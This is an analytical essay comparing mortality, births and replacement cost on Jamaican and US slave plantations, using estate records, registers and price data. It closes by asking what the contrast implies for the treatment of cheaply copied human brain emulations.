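# Replacement cost and worker mortality on Caribbean and US slave plantations, and what the contrast implies for copied minds

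## What is being compared, and why bring in copied minds?

From the sixteenth century to the nineteenth, ships carried enslaved Africans across the Atlantic to work in the Americas. SlaveVoyages, an online database that historians built from records of some 36,000 voyages, estimates that about 12.5 million people left Africa and 10.7 million survived the crossing. Their fate after that depended a great deal on where they landed. In the sugar colonies of the Caribbean, deaths exceeded births for most of the history of slavery, and owners kept up their workforces by buying new captives off the ships. In the part of North America that became the United States, more enslaved people were born than died, and a fairly small number of arrivals grew into a population of almost four million.

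A long-standing economic explanation for the difference is that the cheaper a worker is to replace, the less reason an owner has to spare that worker. If that is right, it should also apply to other kinds of owned worker. The most extreme kind anyone has proposed is a human mind running as software, which its owner could copy for almost nothing. No such mind exists, so all the direct evidence about how owners behave when replacements are cheap must come from cases like the plantations.

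### Two plantation systems

A Caribbean sugar estate was both a farm and a factory. Cut cane spoils quickly, so during the harvest some gangs cut and carted it while others fed the mill and boiled the juice. In *A Tale of Two Plantations*, the historian Richard Dunn studies one such estate, Mesopotamia in western Jamaica, using lists that its managers sent to the owners in England. The owners, a father and son both named Joseph Foster Barham, ran it through attorneys and overseers. In 1762 it held 268 enslaved people. Over the next seventy-two years, the registers show 331 more deaths than births. Another 23 people escaped for good, were sold off the island or gained their freedom. The Barhams bought 415 people in the same period, and the list for 1833 has 329 names. Only 137 of the 415 came straight off African ships, and the rest came from other Jamaican estates.

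Planters in the American South grew tobacco in Virginia and Maryland, rice on the coast of South Carolina and Georgia and, after Eli Whitney invented the cotton gin in 1793, cotton across a belt that eventually reached Texas. Their holdings were small by Jamaican standards. Jenny Bourne of Carleton College gives an average of about ten enslaved people living together in 1860, and fewer than 1% of slaveholders owned more than a hundred people. Almost all southern owners also managed their plantations in person. Dunn's Virginian case is Mount Airy, where the Tayloe family's records show 293 more births than deaths between 1809 and 1863. The Tayloes treated this growth as a surplus. They sold people or moved them to other work sites, and sent more than two hundred of them eight hundred miles to the cotton country, breaking up families. Population growth is therefore a poor guide to how kindly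 owners treated the people they enslaved.

### How many came, and how many were left

In older comparisons, based on the historian Philip Curtin's 1969 count, about 750,000 Africans were brought to Jamaica, and just over 300,000 Black people lived there when slavery ended in 1838. For North America, the figures are about 427,000 Africans brought in and more than ten times that number of Black inhabitants in 1865. Dunn's figure for Africans brought to Jamaica is much higher, at about 1,017,000 between the English conquest of 1655 and the end of the slave trade.

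Most of that gap consists of captives whom merchants shipped onward, since Jamaica was a depot for the Spanish colonies. Dunn estimates that there were about 210,000 of them, which leaves about 807,000 who stayed. That is about 8 percent more than the old figure of 750,000, but newer voyage data have raised the estimate for the whole Caribbean by about the same proportion since Curtin wrote, from 4.68 million to 5.07 million. The old figure was therefore probably a count of only the captives who stayed in Jamaica.

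Any error in the count of re-exports also affects the estimate of how many people lived and died on the island. Sheridan (1983), in *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808*, used records of the duties that the colony charged on captives entering and leaving. He counted 828,185 imports, 193,597 re-exports and 634,588 people kept, and he treats all three figures as minimums because smugglers evaded the duty in both directions. Borucki, Eltis and Wheat, in *Notes on the Estimates of the Intra-American Slave trade*, combined the tax returns with records of individual voyages and added a tenth for unreported departures. They estimated that 155,500 people left Jamaica for Spanish America between 1701 and 1789, 84 percent of all those re-exported, and that another 32,000 had left before 1701. Adding the other destinations, and Sheridan's figures for the years after 1790, brings total re-exports to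 around 245,000, somewhat above Dunn's number. That would mean Jamaica kept about 770,000 people. The best current estimate is roughly 800,000, perhaps a little fewer.

For North America, Dunn takes 388,747 direct arrivals from the 2013 edition of the voyage database. America's Black Holocaust Museum's *How Many Africans Were Really Taken to the U.S* adds the 60,000 to 70,000 who, by some scholars' estimates, came by way of the Caribbean, which brings the total to about 450,000. The census figures that Bourne reproduces show 3,950,511 enslaved people in the South in 1860 and another 253,082 free people whom the census classed as nonwhite. The familiar statement that the enslaved population grew to ten times the number imported is correct if one counts only direct arrivals, but the multiple is closer to nine if one includes arrivals from the Caribbean.

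| Place | Arrivals who stayed | Black population | Alive per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | about 800,000 | 385,000 in 1807 | 0.5 |
| Jamaica | about 800,000 | just over 300,000 in 1838 | 0.4 |
| Virginia | about 101,000 | 410,000 in 1807 | 4 |
| United States | about 450,000 | 4.2 million in the South in 1860 | 9 |

The two rows for 1807 make the fairest comparison, since the American population in the last row had another half-century to grow. Virginia had taken in about an eighth as many Africans as Jamaica kept, but it had a larger Black population. The contrast is just as large across the hemisphere. About 4 percent of the Africans who survived the crossing went to the United States, yet by 1825, on Bourne's figures, 36 percent of the enslaved people in the Americas lived there.

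Jamaica's enslaved population rose for most of the eighteenth century, but only because slave ships kept bringing more people. Sheridan calculates that owners needed some 575,000 new labourers over the century to enlarge the enslaved population by about 250,000. In the years he samples, net imports were between 4 and 7 percent of the enslaved population already there.

### Separating births from deaths

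Population totals combine births and deaths, so separating them requires a few exact terms. Suppose an estate has 300 people, and in one year 12 of them die, 7 children are born and the owner buys 8 more people. The death rate is 12 in 300, or 40 per 1,000. Natural increase means births minus deaths, leaving out arrivals and departures. Here it is minus 5, and historians call a negative result natural decrease. Because of the purchases, the estate still ends the year with 303 people, and someone who looked only at the total would think it was thriving.

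Now suppose that half of the dead had come from Africa within the past two years. Historians call the first one to three years after arrival "seasoning", when death rates were highest, largely because newcomers met diseases to which they had no resistance. Enslaved people born in the Americas, called creoles, never went through it. An estate that bought many Africans therefore tended to have a high death rate even if its owner drove people no harder than the neighbours did.

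Purchases also affect births. In Sheridan's figures for 121 cargoes landed in Jamaica between 1764 and 1784, there were about nine males for every five females, partly because planters preferred young men for field labour and partly because African sellers offered fewer women. A population with few women has few births, however long its members live. So the totals in the table cannot by themselves show that Jamaican owners worked people to death.

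### When the supply stopped

Britain and the United States both passed laws against the slave trade in March 1807. The U.S. *Act to prohibit the importation of Slaves*, approved on 2 March, made it unlawful from 1 January 1808 to bring anyone into the country from abroad to hold or sell as a slave. The British Act of 25 March, reproduced in pdavis.nl's *Legislation on the slave trade*, outlawed the trade from 1 May 1807, though ships that had cleared from Britain by then could still land captives in the West Indies until 1 March 1808. Virginia had closed its own ports to the trade in 1778, when, in Dunn's account, it already had as many enslaved Africans as it wanted.

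Neither Act freed people who were already enslaved. The American Act also allowed the domestic trade to continue. A captain could carry enslaved people along the coast from one state to another if his vessel was at least forty tons and he swore to a list of each person's name, sex, age and height. After 1808, a cotton planter in Mississippi could no longer buy people from Africa, but he could buy them from Virginia at whatever price Virginians would accept.

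### The claim

The claim to be tested is that the cheaper a replacement, the harder an owner works people and the sooner they die.

Replacement cost here means what an owner must spend to replace a worker who dies or can no longer work. For a Jamaican planter before 1808, that was mainly the price of a captive from a ship, plus the risk of losing the newcomer during seasoning. For a Virginia planter, it was the cost of raising a child to working age, or the price of an adult someone else had raised.

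For the claim about deaths to hold, replacements must have been cheaper in the Caribbean, owners must have known this and driven people harder because of it, and the driving must have caused the deaths, rather than fevers or hunger that would have struck under any owner. Historians do not agree that cost was the deciding factor. Sheridan notes that raising a creole generally cost a planter more than buying an African, and lists this among the causes of Jamaica's losses, along with overwork, poor food, disease and brutal punishment. Bourne attributes the American growth to a more even balance of men and women, a better climate and crops that were less gruelling than sugar. If she is right, the enslaved workforce might still have grown in the US and shrunk in Jamaica even if captives had been cheaper in the US.

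### Copied minds

An emulation is a working software model of a particular human brain, one that thinks and acts as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the original. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up. An emulation also has to reproduce the processes in the brain that cause those outputs, so it would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

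Nobody has emulated a human, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe validated emulations of worms, larval fish and flies as work still to be done. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems ran a model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons in a simulated body. The simulated fly walked and groomed itself, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that it cannot form a memory. The largest brain map so far, announced in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* in September 2026, is also of a fruit fly. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as Eon's model. A Stanford group plans a "digital twin" of the human brain, trained on five years of new data, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether it is feasible. The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) places human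 emulations in the distant future or after human-level AI, if they come at all, but allows that AI could speed up the work.

The first emulation of a person would presumably be very expensive, but the second would not, because whoever holds a program's files can run it again. An owner could keep a saved state, a record of the emulation at one moment, and start as many copies from it as there were computers to run them. Each copy would need hardware and electricity, but replacing one copy with another on the same machine would not raise those costs. The owner would lose only what the first copy had learned since the save.

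A captive from Africa always cost more than a copied mind would. Someone had to seize each person, march them to the coast and feed them on a voyage that killed many. The planter then had to wait through the seasoning and teach the newcomer the work. A copy would have the original's skills and could start at once. If owners take less care of workers who are cheaper to replace, and this stays true as the cost of a replacement falls towards zero, the owner of an emulation would have less reason to spare it than any sugar planter had to spare a field hand. Evidence from the slave trade can test whether owners took less care when replacements were cheaper, but not whether this holds near zero, because no buyer in Kingston ever paid a price that low.

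## How much higher was Caribbean mortality, and how much did missing births matter?

Nobody counted deaths across Jamaica in the eighteenth century, so historians infer them. They compare the change in the enslaved population between two dates with the number of captives who arrived in that time and stayed. If the population grew by less than the number of arrivals, the shortfall is mostly natural decrease, plus a small number of people who escaped or gained their freedom.

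### Losses inferred from imports

Sheridan puts the enslaved population of Jamaica at 200,000 in 1775 and 300,000 in 1800. By his import figures, owners kept roughly 220,000 new arrivals over those twenty-five years. If births had matched deaths, the population would have been about 420,000 in 1800, or 120,000 higher than it was. That shortfall averages 4,800 people a year, or 1.9 percent of an average population of 250,000.

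Sheridan's own figures for the yearly loss in the four quarters of the century are 3.6, 3.5, 2.7 and 2.0 percent. Recalculating the 1750 to 1775 figure from his tables gives a result closer to 2 percent than to 2.7, so the timing of the decline is less certain than the decline itself. His import figures are also minimums. If smugglers landed an extra thousand captives a year in the last quarter, the yearly loss in that period was about 0.4 percentage points higher than he thought.

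Sheridan calls these percentages a "mortality rate", but they are rates of natural decrease. A population that loses 2 percent a year might have 40 deaths and 20 births per 1,000 people, or 60 deaths and 40 births. Sheridan credits the improvement partly to better food, clothing, housing and medical care, and partly to growing proportions of creoles and women. A higher proportion of women would have meant more births, so the yearly loss could have shrunk even if the death rate stayed the same.

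### Deaths in the first years

The historian Philip Curtin estimated that perhaps a third of new arrivals died during seasoning. That rate would mean about 73,000 deaths among the 220,000 people who arrived between 1775 and 1800, or three fifths of the 120,000 missing. If only a quarter died, seasoning would still account for nearly half of the loss.

Curtin also saw how these losses could perpetuate themselves. Few women survived, and those who did were often too ill to bear children, so the planters had to buy more slaves.

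Cheap captives could therefore raise the death rate through seasoning as well as through harder driving. Newcomers were exposed to seasoning when a planter bought them, and he would have had no deaths from it if he had relied on children born on the estate instead.

### Following people by name

Estate lists avoid some of the guesswork. The annual lists from Mesopotamia, the Jamaican sugar estate in Dunn's study, name 1,103 people between 1762 and 1833 and record 420 births and 751 deaths. Interpolating between Dunn's population counts gives an average of about 345 people, and so roughly 17 births and 30 deaths per 1,000 people a year.

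Dunn thinks the bookkeepers left out many babies who died within hours or days of birth. Each omission removes one birth and one death from the records, so the recorded birth and death rates are both too low, but the excess of deaths over births does not change.

Older lists from the same estate allow a check that does not depend on births. An inventory of 1727 names ninety people, of whom sixty-seven reappear in 1736, forty-two in 1744 and twenty-two in 1762. Of the 248 people on the 1736 list, seventy-four were still at Mesopotamia in 1762. The 1727 group shrank by an average of about 4 percent a year, and the 1736 group by about 4.6 percent.

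The historian Michael Tadman calculated from the 1850 and 1860 censuses how many enslaved people in the American South survived a decade. At his rates, a typical population would have lost about 2 percent of its members a year. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because people followed for twenty-six or thirty-five years grow old, and some people missing from the later Jamaican lists may have been sold. Most of the adults on the 1736 list had also arrived at the estate within the previous nine years, so some were probably still going through seasoning. Even so, a loss of twice the American rate is hard to explain by ageing and sales alone.

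Some people at Mesopotamia still lived a long time. A woman named Love, who was about fifteen in 1727, worked in the field gang for some forty years and died at about eighty-three. Parry, a driver (the man in charge of a field gang), lived to about eighty-two. Dunn notes that those who escaped an early death often spent their last years as invalids.

Dunn traced 973 people at Mount Airy, the Virginia plantation, between 1808 and 1865. *From Minnesota to Barbados*, his Commonplace account of the research, reports nearly two recorded births for every death there, and nearly two deaths for every birth at Mesopotamia. Births at Mount Airy exceeded deaths by 293, which implies about 600 births and a little over 300 deaths. The Tayloes moved 329 people to distant work sites and sold 99. These 428 people far outnumbered the natural increase, so the population at Mount Airy must have fallen unless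 the family brought in many others.

### The government registers

After 1807, the British government wanted to stop planters from importing captives illegally, and in 1816 it had its colonies register everyone they held in slavery. *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* (Ward, 2022) reports that a full census of Jamaica in 1817 recorded each person's name, sex, age and origin (African or creole). Owners then reported births, deaths, sales, escapes and grants of freedom every third year until 1832.

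These are the best data on any large Caribbean slave population, but they have the same weakness as the Mesopotamia lists. Higman (1986) warns in *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century* that owners under-reported both births and deaths. Babies who were born and died between two returns would have been especially easy to leave out.

On Higman's figures, the enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834, about 6 per 1,000 a year. In Jamaica it fell from 347,000 in 1810 to 319,000 in 1830, about 4 per 1,000 a year. Sheridan estimates that the yearly loss in the eighteenth century was between 20 and 36 per 1,000. Ward attributes most of the later loss to the ageing of the last people brought from Africa.

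The statistician A. M. Tulloch, who studied the registers early on, concluded that the population was shrinking almost entirely because of deaths. *Medical Statistics* (1837), a digest of his work, gives an annual death rate of 1 in 36 (28 per 1,000) for enslaved people in the West Indies, against 1 in 51 (20 per 1,000) in Britain. Among adults, men died at nearly twice the rate of women. Tulloch also estimated the decline at a tenth of the population every fourteen years, or about 7 per 1,000 a year. But a death rate of 28 and a decline of 7 imply only about 21 births per 1,000, compared with more than 50 in the United States. At the US birth rate, the West Indian population would have grown quickly despite Tulloch's death rate.

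He denied that slavery was to blame and argued that Africans' constitutions were unsuited to the climate, a common racial theory at the time. His comparison with Britain could not show this, because the two populations differed in work, food and legal status as well as in climate and ancestry.

Registers can also show whether deaths varied with the work. In an earlier study of Jamaica, Higman found that people had a better chance of survival wherever they were not producing sugar, though he doubted that any single cause explained the whole pattern. The Dutch colony of Suriname has comparable records. *Slavery in Suriname* (2023) describes how hundreds of volunteers transcribed them, which let historians assemble the life courses of more than 90,000 people. According to the *Suriname Slave and Emancipation Registers Dataset Version 1.1*, only 42 percent of the registers for 1830 to 1838 survive,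 compared with more than 95 percent for 1851 to 1863.

*Endless Digging and Endless Picking* uses the Surinamese data to explain why plantations went from having more men than women to having more women than men. The plantations stood on polders, which are drained and embanked fields. Managers preferred men for building and maintaining them, and this heavy, unhealthy work killed many of those men. Since men and women lived in the same climate, the finding is fairly good evidence that work itself could raise death rates. It does not show how much of the difference in mortality between sugar and other crops came from the work.

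*Unravelling Mortality in Enslavement* (2024) finds that the enslaved population of Curaçao, a Dutch island too dry for large sugar estates, grew by natural increase in the nineteenth century, contrary to the general Caribbean pattern.

### Why the American population grew

The US slave population grew even though its children were in poor health. *Estimating Neonatal Mortality Rates from the Heights of Children* (Steckel 1985) used more than 10,000 lists that captains in the coastal trade had to keep, which recorded the heights of 50,606 people. Children aged three to six were about five inches shorter than modern children, and most were shorter than 99 percent of modern children their age. Steckel estimated their average birth weight at about 5.1 pounds, using data from twentieth-century populations for which both birth weight and childhood height were known. That is as low as in the poorest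 countries of the mid-twentieth century.

Steckel put much of the blame on the field work required of pregnant women. He also found that children caught up a good deal after joining the adult workforce at ten to twelve, apparently because owners fed workers better than children. Tadman suspects that the adults on these lists were taller than average, since traders selected strong people to sell. In one small sample of field hands from two plantations, men averaged under 65 inches, compared with 67 in the shipping lists.

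In separate work, Steckel estimated that 46 percent of enslaved children died before the age of fifteen, excluding stillbirths, compared with 28 percent of southern whites. Yet in 1850 the two groups had nearly the same number of children under ten for every 1,000 women of childbearing age, 1,354 and 1,353. Since more enslaved children died, enslaved women must have given birth considerably more often. Haines, an economic historian at Colgate University, estimates their fertility at between seven and eight children per woman in the middle of the century.

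These deaths count against a simple version of the replacement-cost argument. By that argument, enslaved children should have been worth protecting once southern owners could no longer buy captives from Africa, yet nearly half of them died.

### Deaths or births?

The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that death rates in the Caribbean were only slightly higher than in the United States, and that the large difference was in birth rates. They attributed much of the gap in births to African customs of long breastfeeding, which delays the next pregnancy. Their death rates came from an adjusted version of Higman's data for Jamaica from 1817 to 1834. Tadman objected that the slave ships had stopped coming a decade before those figures began. By then, deaths from seasoning had ended and the numbers of men and women had become more even.

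Crude rates show why the years after 1817 seem to support Fogel and Engerman. *Demography of Slavery*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Minnesota, gives early nineteenth-century birth rates of 53 per 1,000 in the United States and 23 in Jamaica. The American population grew naturally by about 25 percent a decade, or 23 per 1,000 a year, which implies a death rate of about 30. Jamaica's population was falling by 4 per 1,000 a year, which implies a death rate of about 27. On these numbers, the death rate was slightly higher in the United States than in Jamaica, and Jamaica's lower birth rate explains more than the whole gap in growth.

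That is misleading, because small children die at much higher rates than adults, and a population with few births has few small children. Separating deaths before and after age fifteen is more useful.

If 46 percent of children in the United States died before fifteen, childhood deaths came to about 23 per 1,000 people a year. This is slightly less than 46 percent of the birth rate of 53 per 1,000, because some of the children who died in any year were born earlier, when there were fewer births. The remaining 7 deaths per 1,000 were among people fifteen or older. Jamaica has no equally good estimate, but if the same proportion of recorded children died there, it would have had 11 childhood deaths and 16 later deaths per 1,000 people a year.

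The table adds an estimate for Jamaica from 1775 to 1800, using Sheridan's decrease of 20 per 1,000 and assuming that the birth rate was already 23. All figures are per 1,000 people a year.

| Population | Births | Deaths before 15 | Deaths after 15 | Natural increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States before 1860 | 53 | 23 | 7 | +23 |
| Jamaica, 1810–1830 | 23 | 11 | 16 | −4 |
| Jamaica, 1775–1800 | 23 | 11 | 32 | −20 |

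Between 1810 and 1830, natural increase in Jamaica was 27 per 1,000 below the American level. Births minus childhood deaths came to 30 per 1,000 in the United States and 12 in Jamaica, a difference of 18. This shortage of surviving children accounts for two thirds of the gap, and deaths after age fifteen account for the other third.

Before 1800 the gap was 43 per 1,000. The shortage of children again accounts for 18 of that. Seasoning, if it killed a third of newcomers, accounts for about 12. Nearly all these deaths would have been among people over fifteen, since Sheridan reports that 93 percent of a sample of captives landed in the 1790s were adults. The remaining 13, or 30 percent of the gap, came from higher death rates among adults who had survived seasoning.

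In both periods, extra deaths among seasoned adults account for about 30% of the difference in growth. Only these deaths fit the ordinary meaning of "worked to death", and overwork did not cause all of them, because some were due to fevers or hunger.

The estimate is rough, mainly because nobody knows how many Jamaican children died. If the share of children with recorded births who died was between 35 and 60 percent, the adult share for 1810 to 1830 could be as high as 44 percent or as low as 22. Tadman calculated that extra deaths above the age of ten accounted for 44 percent of the shortfall in Louisiana's sugar parishes in the 1850s, where the workforce was American-born. Fogel and Engerman were therefore right that births mattered more than deaths, but adults in Jamaica probably did die much faster than adults in the United States, even after the slave ships stopped coming.

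### Why there were so few children

The missing births may have been a result of overwork. A shortage of women cannot explain most of them. Morgan (2006), in *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834*, notes that women already made up 40 to 50 percent of the people on Jamaican sugar estates in the late eighteenth century. If women were 45 percent of the population and gave birth as often as American women, the birth rate would have been about 48 per 1,000. By the time of the registers, women were in the majority in most British colonies, but Jamaica's birth rate was still only 23 per 1,000.

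According to Morgan, about half of enslaved women in the British Caribbean were childless in the middle of the eighteenth century and as many as a third at emancipation, compared with 10 percent in the United States. If a third of enslaved women in the United States had been childless, and the others had had as many children as they did, the birth rate there would have dropped from 53 to about 39. That drop is almost half of the difference from Jamaica. The rest must come from mothers having fewer children, a population with more older women, and unrecorded births.

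Morgan attributes the low birth rate mainly to poor food and the harsh routine of sugar work, made worse by disease. Higman's evidence on who did that work supports this. Men on the sugar estates could move into skilled trades, but women had few alternatives to field work, and more than 80 percent of them were doing it by about age thirty. They dug cane holes and worked nights in the mill alongside the men, with only some concessions for pregnancy and nursing.

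The lack of relatives may have caused further deaths. Researchers at Radboud University studied more than 19,000 children born into slavery in Suriname between 1830 and 1863. Children with grandmothers, aunts or uncles present were more likely to survive, but nobody could make up for the loss of a mother in the first year of life. People who came off slave ships seldom had such relatives nearby. An owner who replaced dead workers by buying strangers therefore also reduced the next generation's chances of survival.

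## Did Caribbean planters think it cheaper to buy people than to raise them?

In *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade* (1788), John Newton, a former English slave-ship captain who had turned against the trade, recalls what he heard from the planter who received his captives in Antigua in 1751. The planter said that people had calculated, as exactly as they could, which of two ways of managing enslaved workers cost less. An owner could give them moderate work and enough food to live to old age, or he could strain them to the utmost on poor food, wear them out "before they became useless", and buy others. The second way had come out much cheaper. The planter added that he could name several estates in Antigua where a slave seldom lived more than nine years.

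### How far to trust the story

Newton published this thirty-seven years after the conversation, in a pamphlet against the trade. He warns that after so long he cannot always separate what he saw from what he only heard, and that he spent too little time in the islands to say much firsthand about slavery there. The planter did not claim to have made the calculation himself. So we have the calculation only at third hand, without a price, a death rate or the name of anyone who made it.

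Newton seems to have been a fairly careful witness. He used his journal where he still had it, as when he reports that 62 of 218 captives died on a voyage to South Carolina. He also defends slave traders against charges he thought false, such as the belief that ships' crews kidnapped most of their captives. The planter had no obvious reason to slander other planters. The conversation probably took place, and it is good evidence that some planters talked this way, but poor evidence that their calculations were right or that most owners acted on them.

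The remark about nine years implies much heavier losses than those recorded at Mesopotamia, an estate in Jamaica. About three quarters of the people listed there in 1727 were still there nine years later. New arrivals did worse, but even if a third of them died in seasoning and the rest then died or left at 4.6 percent a year, as people on Mesopotamia's 1736 list did, about half would still have been there nine years after landing. An estate would have had to lose more than a fifth of its people every year for nine in ten to be gone by then. Either the Antiguan estates were exceptionally deadly or the planter exaggerated.

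Burnard's *Plantation Slavery in the British Caribbean* describes the plantations as factories in the fields whose labour relations drove people close to death and made some owners very rich. That fits Newton's story, but an owner could drive people that hard without comparing the cost of two policies.

The planter was also talking about how hard to work adults, which is a separate question from whether to buy workers or raise them from birth, though the price of a captive matters to both. William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the slave trade, raised the second question in the House of Commons in 1789. Sheridan reports that he said the existing system made it more profitable for a planter to import Africans than to rear an infant in the colony, and that he called such profits "the price of blood".

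Wilberforce opposed the slave trade, so his word alone does not establish what planters believed, but historians have reached a similar view. Morgan writes that before 1807 British Caribbean owners compared the cost of buying adult and adolescent Africans with the cost of rearing children, and regarded buying as necessary. Sheridan (1985) writes in *Doctors and Slaves* that planters preferred young men partly because pregnancy and child care periodically took women out of the fields. This suggests that they counted a mother's lost work as part of the cost of raising a child.

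### The argument becomes a rule

The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill turned the planters' reasoning into a general rule. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, he argues that only an owner's humanity and financial interest limit the wretchedness of enslaved people, and then considers financial interest alone. If an owner can import enough grown workers at "a moderate expense", it pays him to work them to death and replace them, because raising children is slow and costly. If captives are hard to get, as Mill thought they usually were in the ancient world, it is generally more profitable to keep up the numbers through births, which requires treating people much better.

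Mill calls it "notorious" that British planters followed the first policy while the slave trade was legal, and says Cuban planters were reportedly still following it. He gives no figures, and he may well have relied on the same antislavery writing that Newton contributed to, so his claim should not count as separate confirmation.

The economist John Elliott Cairnes took the argument further in 1862, during the American Civil War. He reasoned that if owners had to rely on births, those who worked people to death would eventually run out of workers. Once they could buy replacements from elsewhere, how long a worker lived mattered less to them than how much he produced while he lived. Cairnes applied this to the trade within the United States as well as the trade from Africa, since in his view Virginia supplied people to the cotton and sugar country much as Guinea had supplied them to the Caribbean.

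But Mill's argument depends on replacements being cheap, while Cairnes's depends only on their being available. A Mississippi planter had to offer enough to get a Virginian to sell someone the Virginian had already paid to raise. By Mill's reasoning, that price should have given the people sold to Mississippi some protection that captives in Kingston lacked.

Defenders of slavery argued that self-interest protected workers, since an owner had money tied up in them and would no more ruin them than he would ruin a good horse. Mill and Cairnes both accepted that self-interest could protect a worker. But it protects him only up to the cost of replacing him. If a planter can get an equally good worker for £40, counting the risk of seasoning, then a death costs him about £40, even if the person who died would have lived another thirty years.

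The defence also holds only if whoever gives the orders bears the loss. Mesopotamia's owners lived in England and left attorneys and overseers to run the estate, and many other owners were deep in debt. Sheridan thinks absenteeism and debt both contributed to harsh treatment. He cites a 1792 report by the Jamaican Assembly that over twenty years creditors had forced the sale of 177 estates and taken over another 92, while owners had abandoned 55 more. The island had 775 sugar estates in 1774. A planter who expected to lose his estate had little to gain from the health of its workers ten years later. A well-informed observer wrote in 1788 that enslaved people were generally overworked and underfed "even on the mildest and best regulated properties".

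### What a captive cost

The best evidence on prices comes from the sale of people as they came off the ships. *Slave prices, the African slave trade, and productivity in the Caribbean, 1674–1807* (Eltis, Lewis and Richardson, 2005) collects the prices of nearly 230,000 people sold this way. McCusker's *Price of slaves in the Western Hemisphere* gives average prices by period. These averages cover more than the Caribbean, but most of the large buyers were there.

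| Period | Average price in sterling |
|---|---|
| 1675–1688 | £21 |
| 1689–1713 | £31 |
| 1714–1738 | £28 |
| 1749–1753 | £32 |
| 1764–1774 | £44 |
| 1784–1792 | £61 |
| 1793–1807 | £72 |

Between 1689 and 1763 the average price of a captive stayed between £28 and £34. It then more than doubled by the end of the trade. Newton's conversation took place near the end of the stable period, when a captive cost about £32.

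Scattered Jamaican figures follow the same trend at a somewhat lower level. In 1773 a slave dealer there complained that Spanish buyers were offering only £38 for first choice of the captives, "which will never do". Sheridan puts the average Jamaican price at £45 in 1792–95 and £58 in 1796–99.

The burden of replacing an enslaved worker rose by less than the price, which was three and a half times as high in 1800 as in 1680. Some of the increase was wartime inflation, and some reflected the growing value of what enslaved people produced, which meant planters could afford to pay more for them. Eltis and colleagues used the prices of captives and of sugar to estimate productivity, and found that it rose throughout the Caribbean. Output from a given amount of labour, land and equipment may have doubled.

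A planter also did not have to pay at once. John Fletcher, a London slave trader, wrote in December 1774 that merchants in Jamaica had to give planters long credit to keep prices up. A planter who bought on credit could pay for a person partly with the proceeds of that person's own work. Sheridan notes that easy credit tempted planters to buy more people than they could properly feed, clothe and house.

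Captives could sell for less than it cost to raise a child because their families had usually paid to raise them and the sellers had not. Curtin estimated that in Africa, raising a child to fourteen cost considerably more than buying a grown captive. Khan (2022) objects that Curtin took his food prices from provisions Europeans bought for the Atlantic crossing, and that those prices included the cost of hauling the food and loading it onto ships. Without those charges, the estimated cost of raising a child would fall and the gap would shrink. Even if the gap disappeared, a raider who seized a grown man would still have paid for the raid but not for the man's upbringing.

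### What a child cost

To compare the two methods fairly, a planter had to value both on the day the worker was ready to start. Money he spent on a baby was tied up for years, during which he could have used it to pay off debt. Suppose each birth costs him M in work the mother misses, a child's upkeep is u a year, the interest rate is i, children start full work after n years, and a share s of them live that long. If nearly all who die do so soon after birth, the cost of each grown worker is:

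M(1 + i)ⁿ ÷ s + u × [(1 + i)ⁿ − 1] ÷ i

The first part is the mother's lost work, with interest, divided by the child's chance of survival, because the planter also loses work over the babies who die. The second part is the upkeep of one survivor, with interest.

The survival figure is Steckel's estimate that 54 percent of enslaved children in the United States reached fifteen. All the other figures are invented. Upkeep is £2 a year, interest is 6 percent, and full work starts at fourteen. The mother's lost work is worth £4 per birth in 1751 and £8 by the end of the trade, because field labour had become more valuable.

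Newly bought people were also at risk of dying soon after they arrived. Worthy Park, a Jamaican sugar estate, bought 144 Africans in 1792 and 81 in 1793, and Sheridan reports that almost a quarter of them died within three years. At that rate, an owner had to buy about four people to have three alive three years later, so each survivor cost about a third more than the price at the ship.

| Cost of one worker | About 1751 | 1793–1807 |
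|---|---|---|
| Price at the ship | £32 | £72 |
| Bought, counting deaths in seasoning | £43 | £96 |
| Raised to fourteen | £59 | £76 |

By these figures, buying a person was £16 cheaper than raising a child in 1751 but £20 more expensive at the end of the slave trade. The planter in Antigua and a reformer in the 1790s could therefore both have been right.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, though. If upkeep was £1 a year instead of £2, a child raised in 1751 cost £38, less than the £43 for a bought worker. Upkeep could have been that low, because enslaved people on many Jamaican estates grew much of their own food. If the interest rate was 10 percent instead of 6, raising a child at the end of the trade cost £112, and buying was cheaper again. Indebted planters therefore had more reason to buy than rich ones. More deaths in later childhood would also favour buying, since the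 planter would have fed those children for years and got little in return.

Children could earn back part of their upkeep before fourteen, but this helped sugar planters less than tobacco and cotton planters, whose crops offered more work that a child could do. A Virginia planter and a Jamaican one who paid the same for food and borrowed at the same rate could therefore have reached different answers about whether buying people was cheaper than raising them.

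Buying people was plausibly cheaper than raising them for most of the eighteenth century, but the calculations do not prove it. Sheridan judged that a creole generally cost more to raise than an African cost to buy, and his judgement is probably a better guide than any calculation based on guessed expenses. It is still only a general judgement, and by the 1790s the difference may have been small or reversed.

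### Buying in a hurry

Even a planter who thought raising children was cheaper might have kept buying people, because a newborn could not cut cane the next year. This delay mattered a great deal after 1791, when enslaved people revolted in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. Just before the revolt, the colony was producing as much as all the British Caribbean colonies combined. With much of that output gone, coffee prices in London more than doubled within five years and raw sugar prices rose by about a fifth.

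Jamaican planters rushed to fill the gap. They and the island's merchants imported 23,018 people in 1793, more than in any other year, although captives were now expensive. At Worthy Park the enslaved population grew from 359 in 1792 to 470 in 1796 only because newcomers were brought in, since 137 people died and 48 were born. Deaths had exceeded births by less before the large purchases, when the estate recorded 74 deaths and 43 births between 1783 and 1791.

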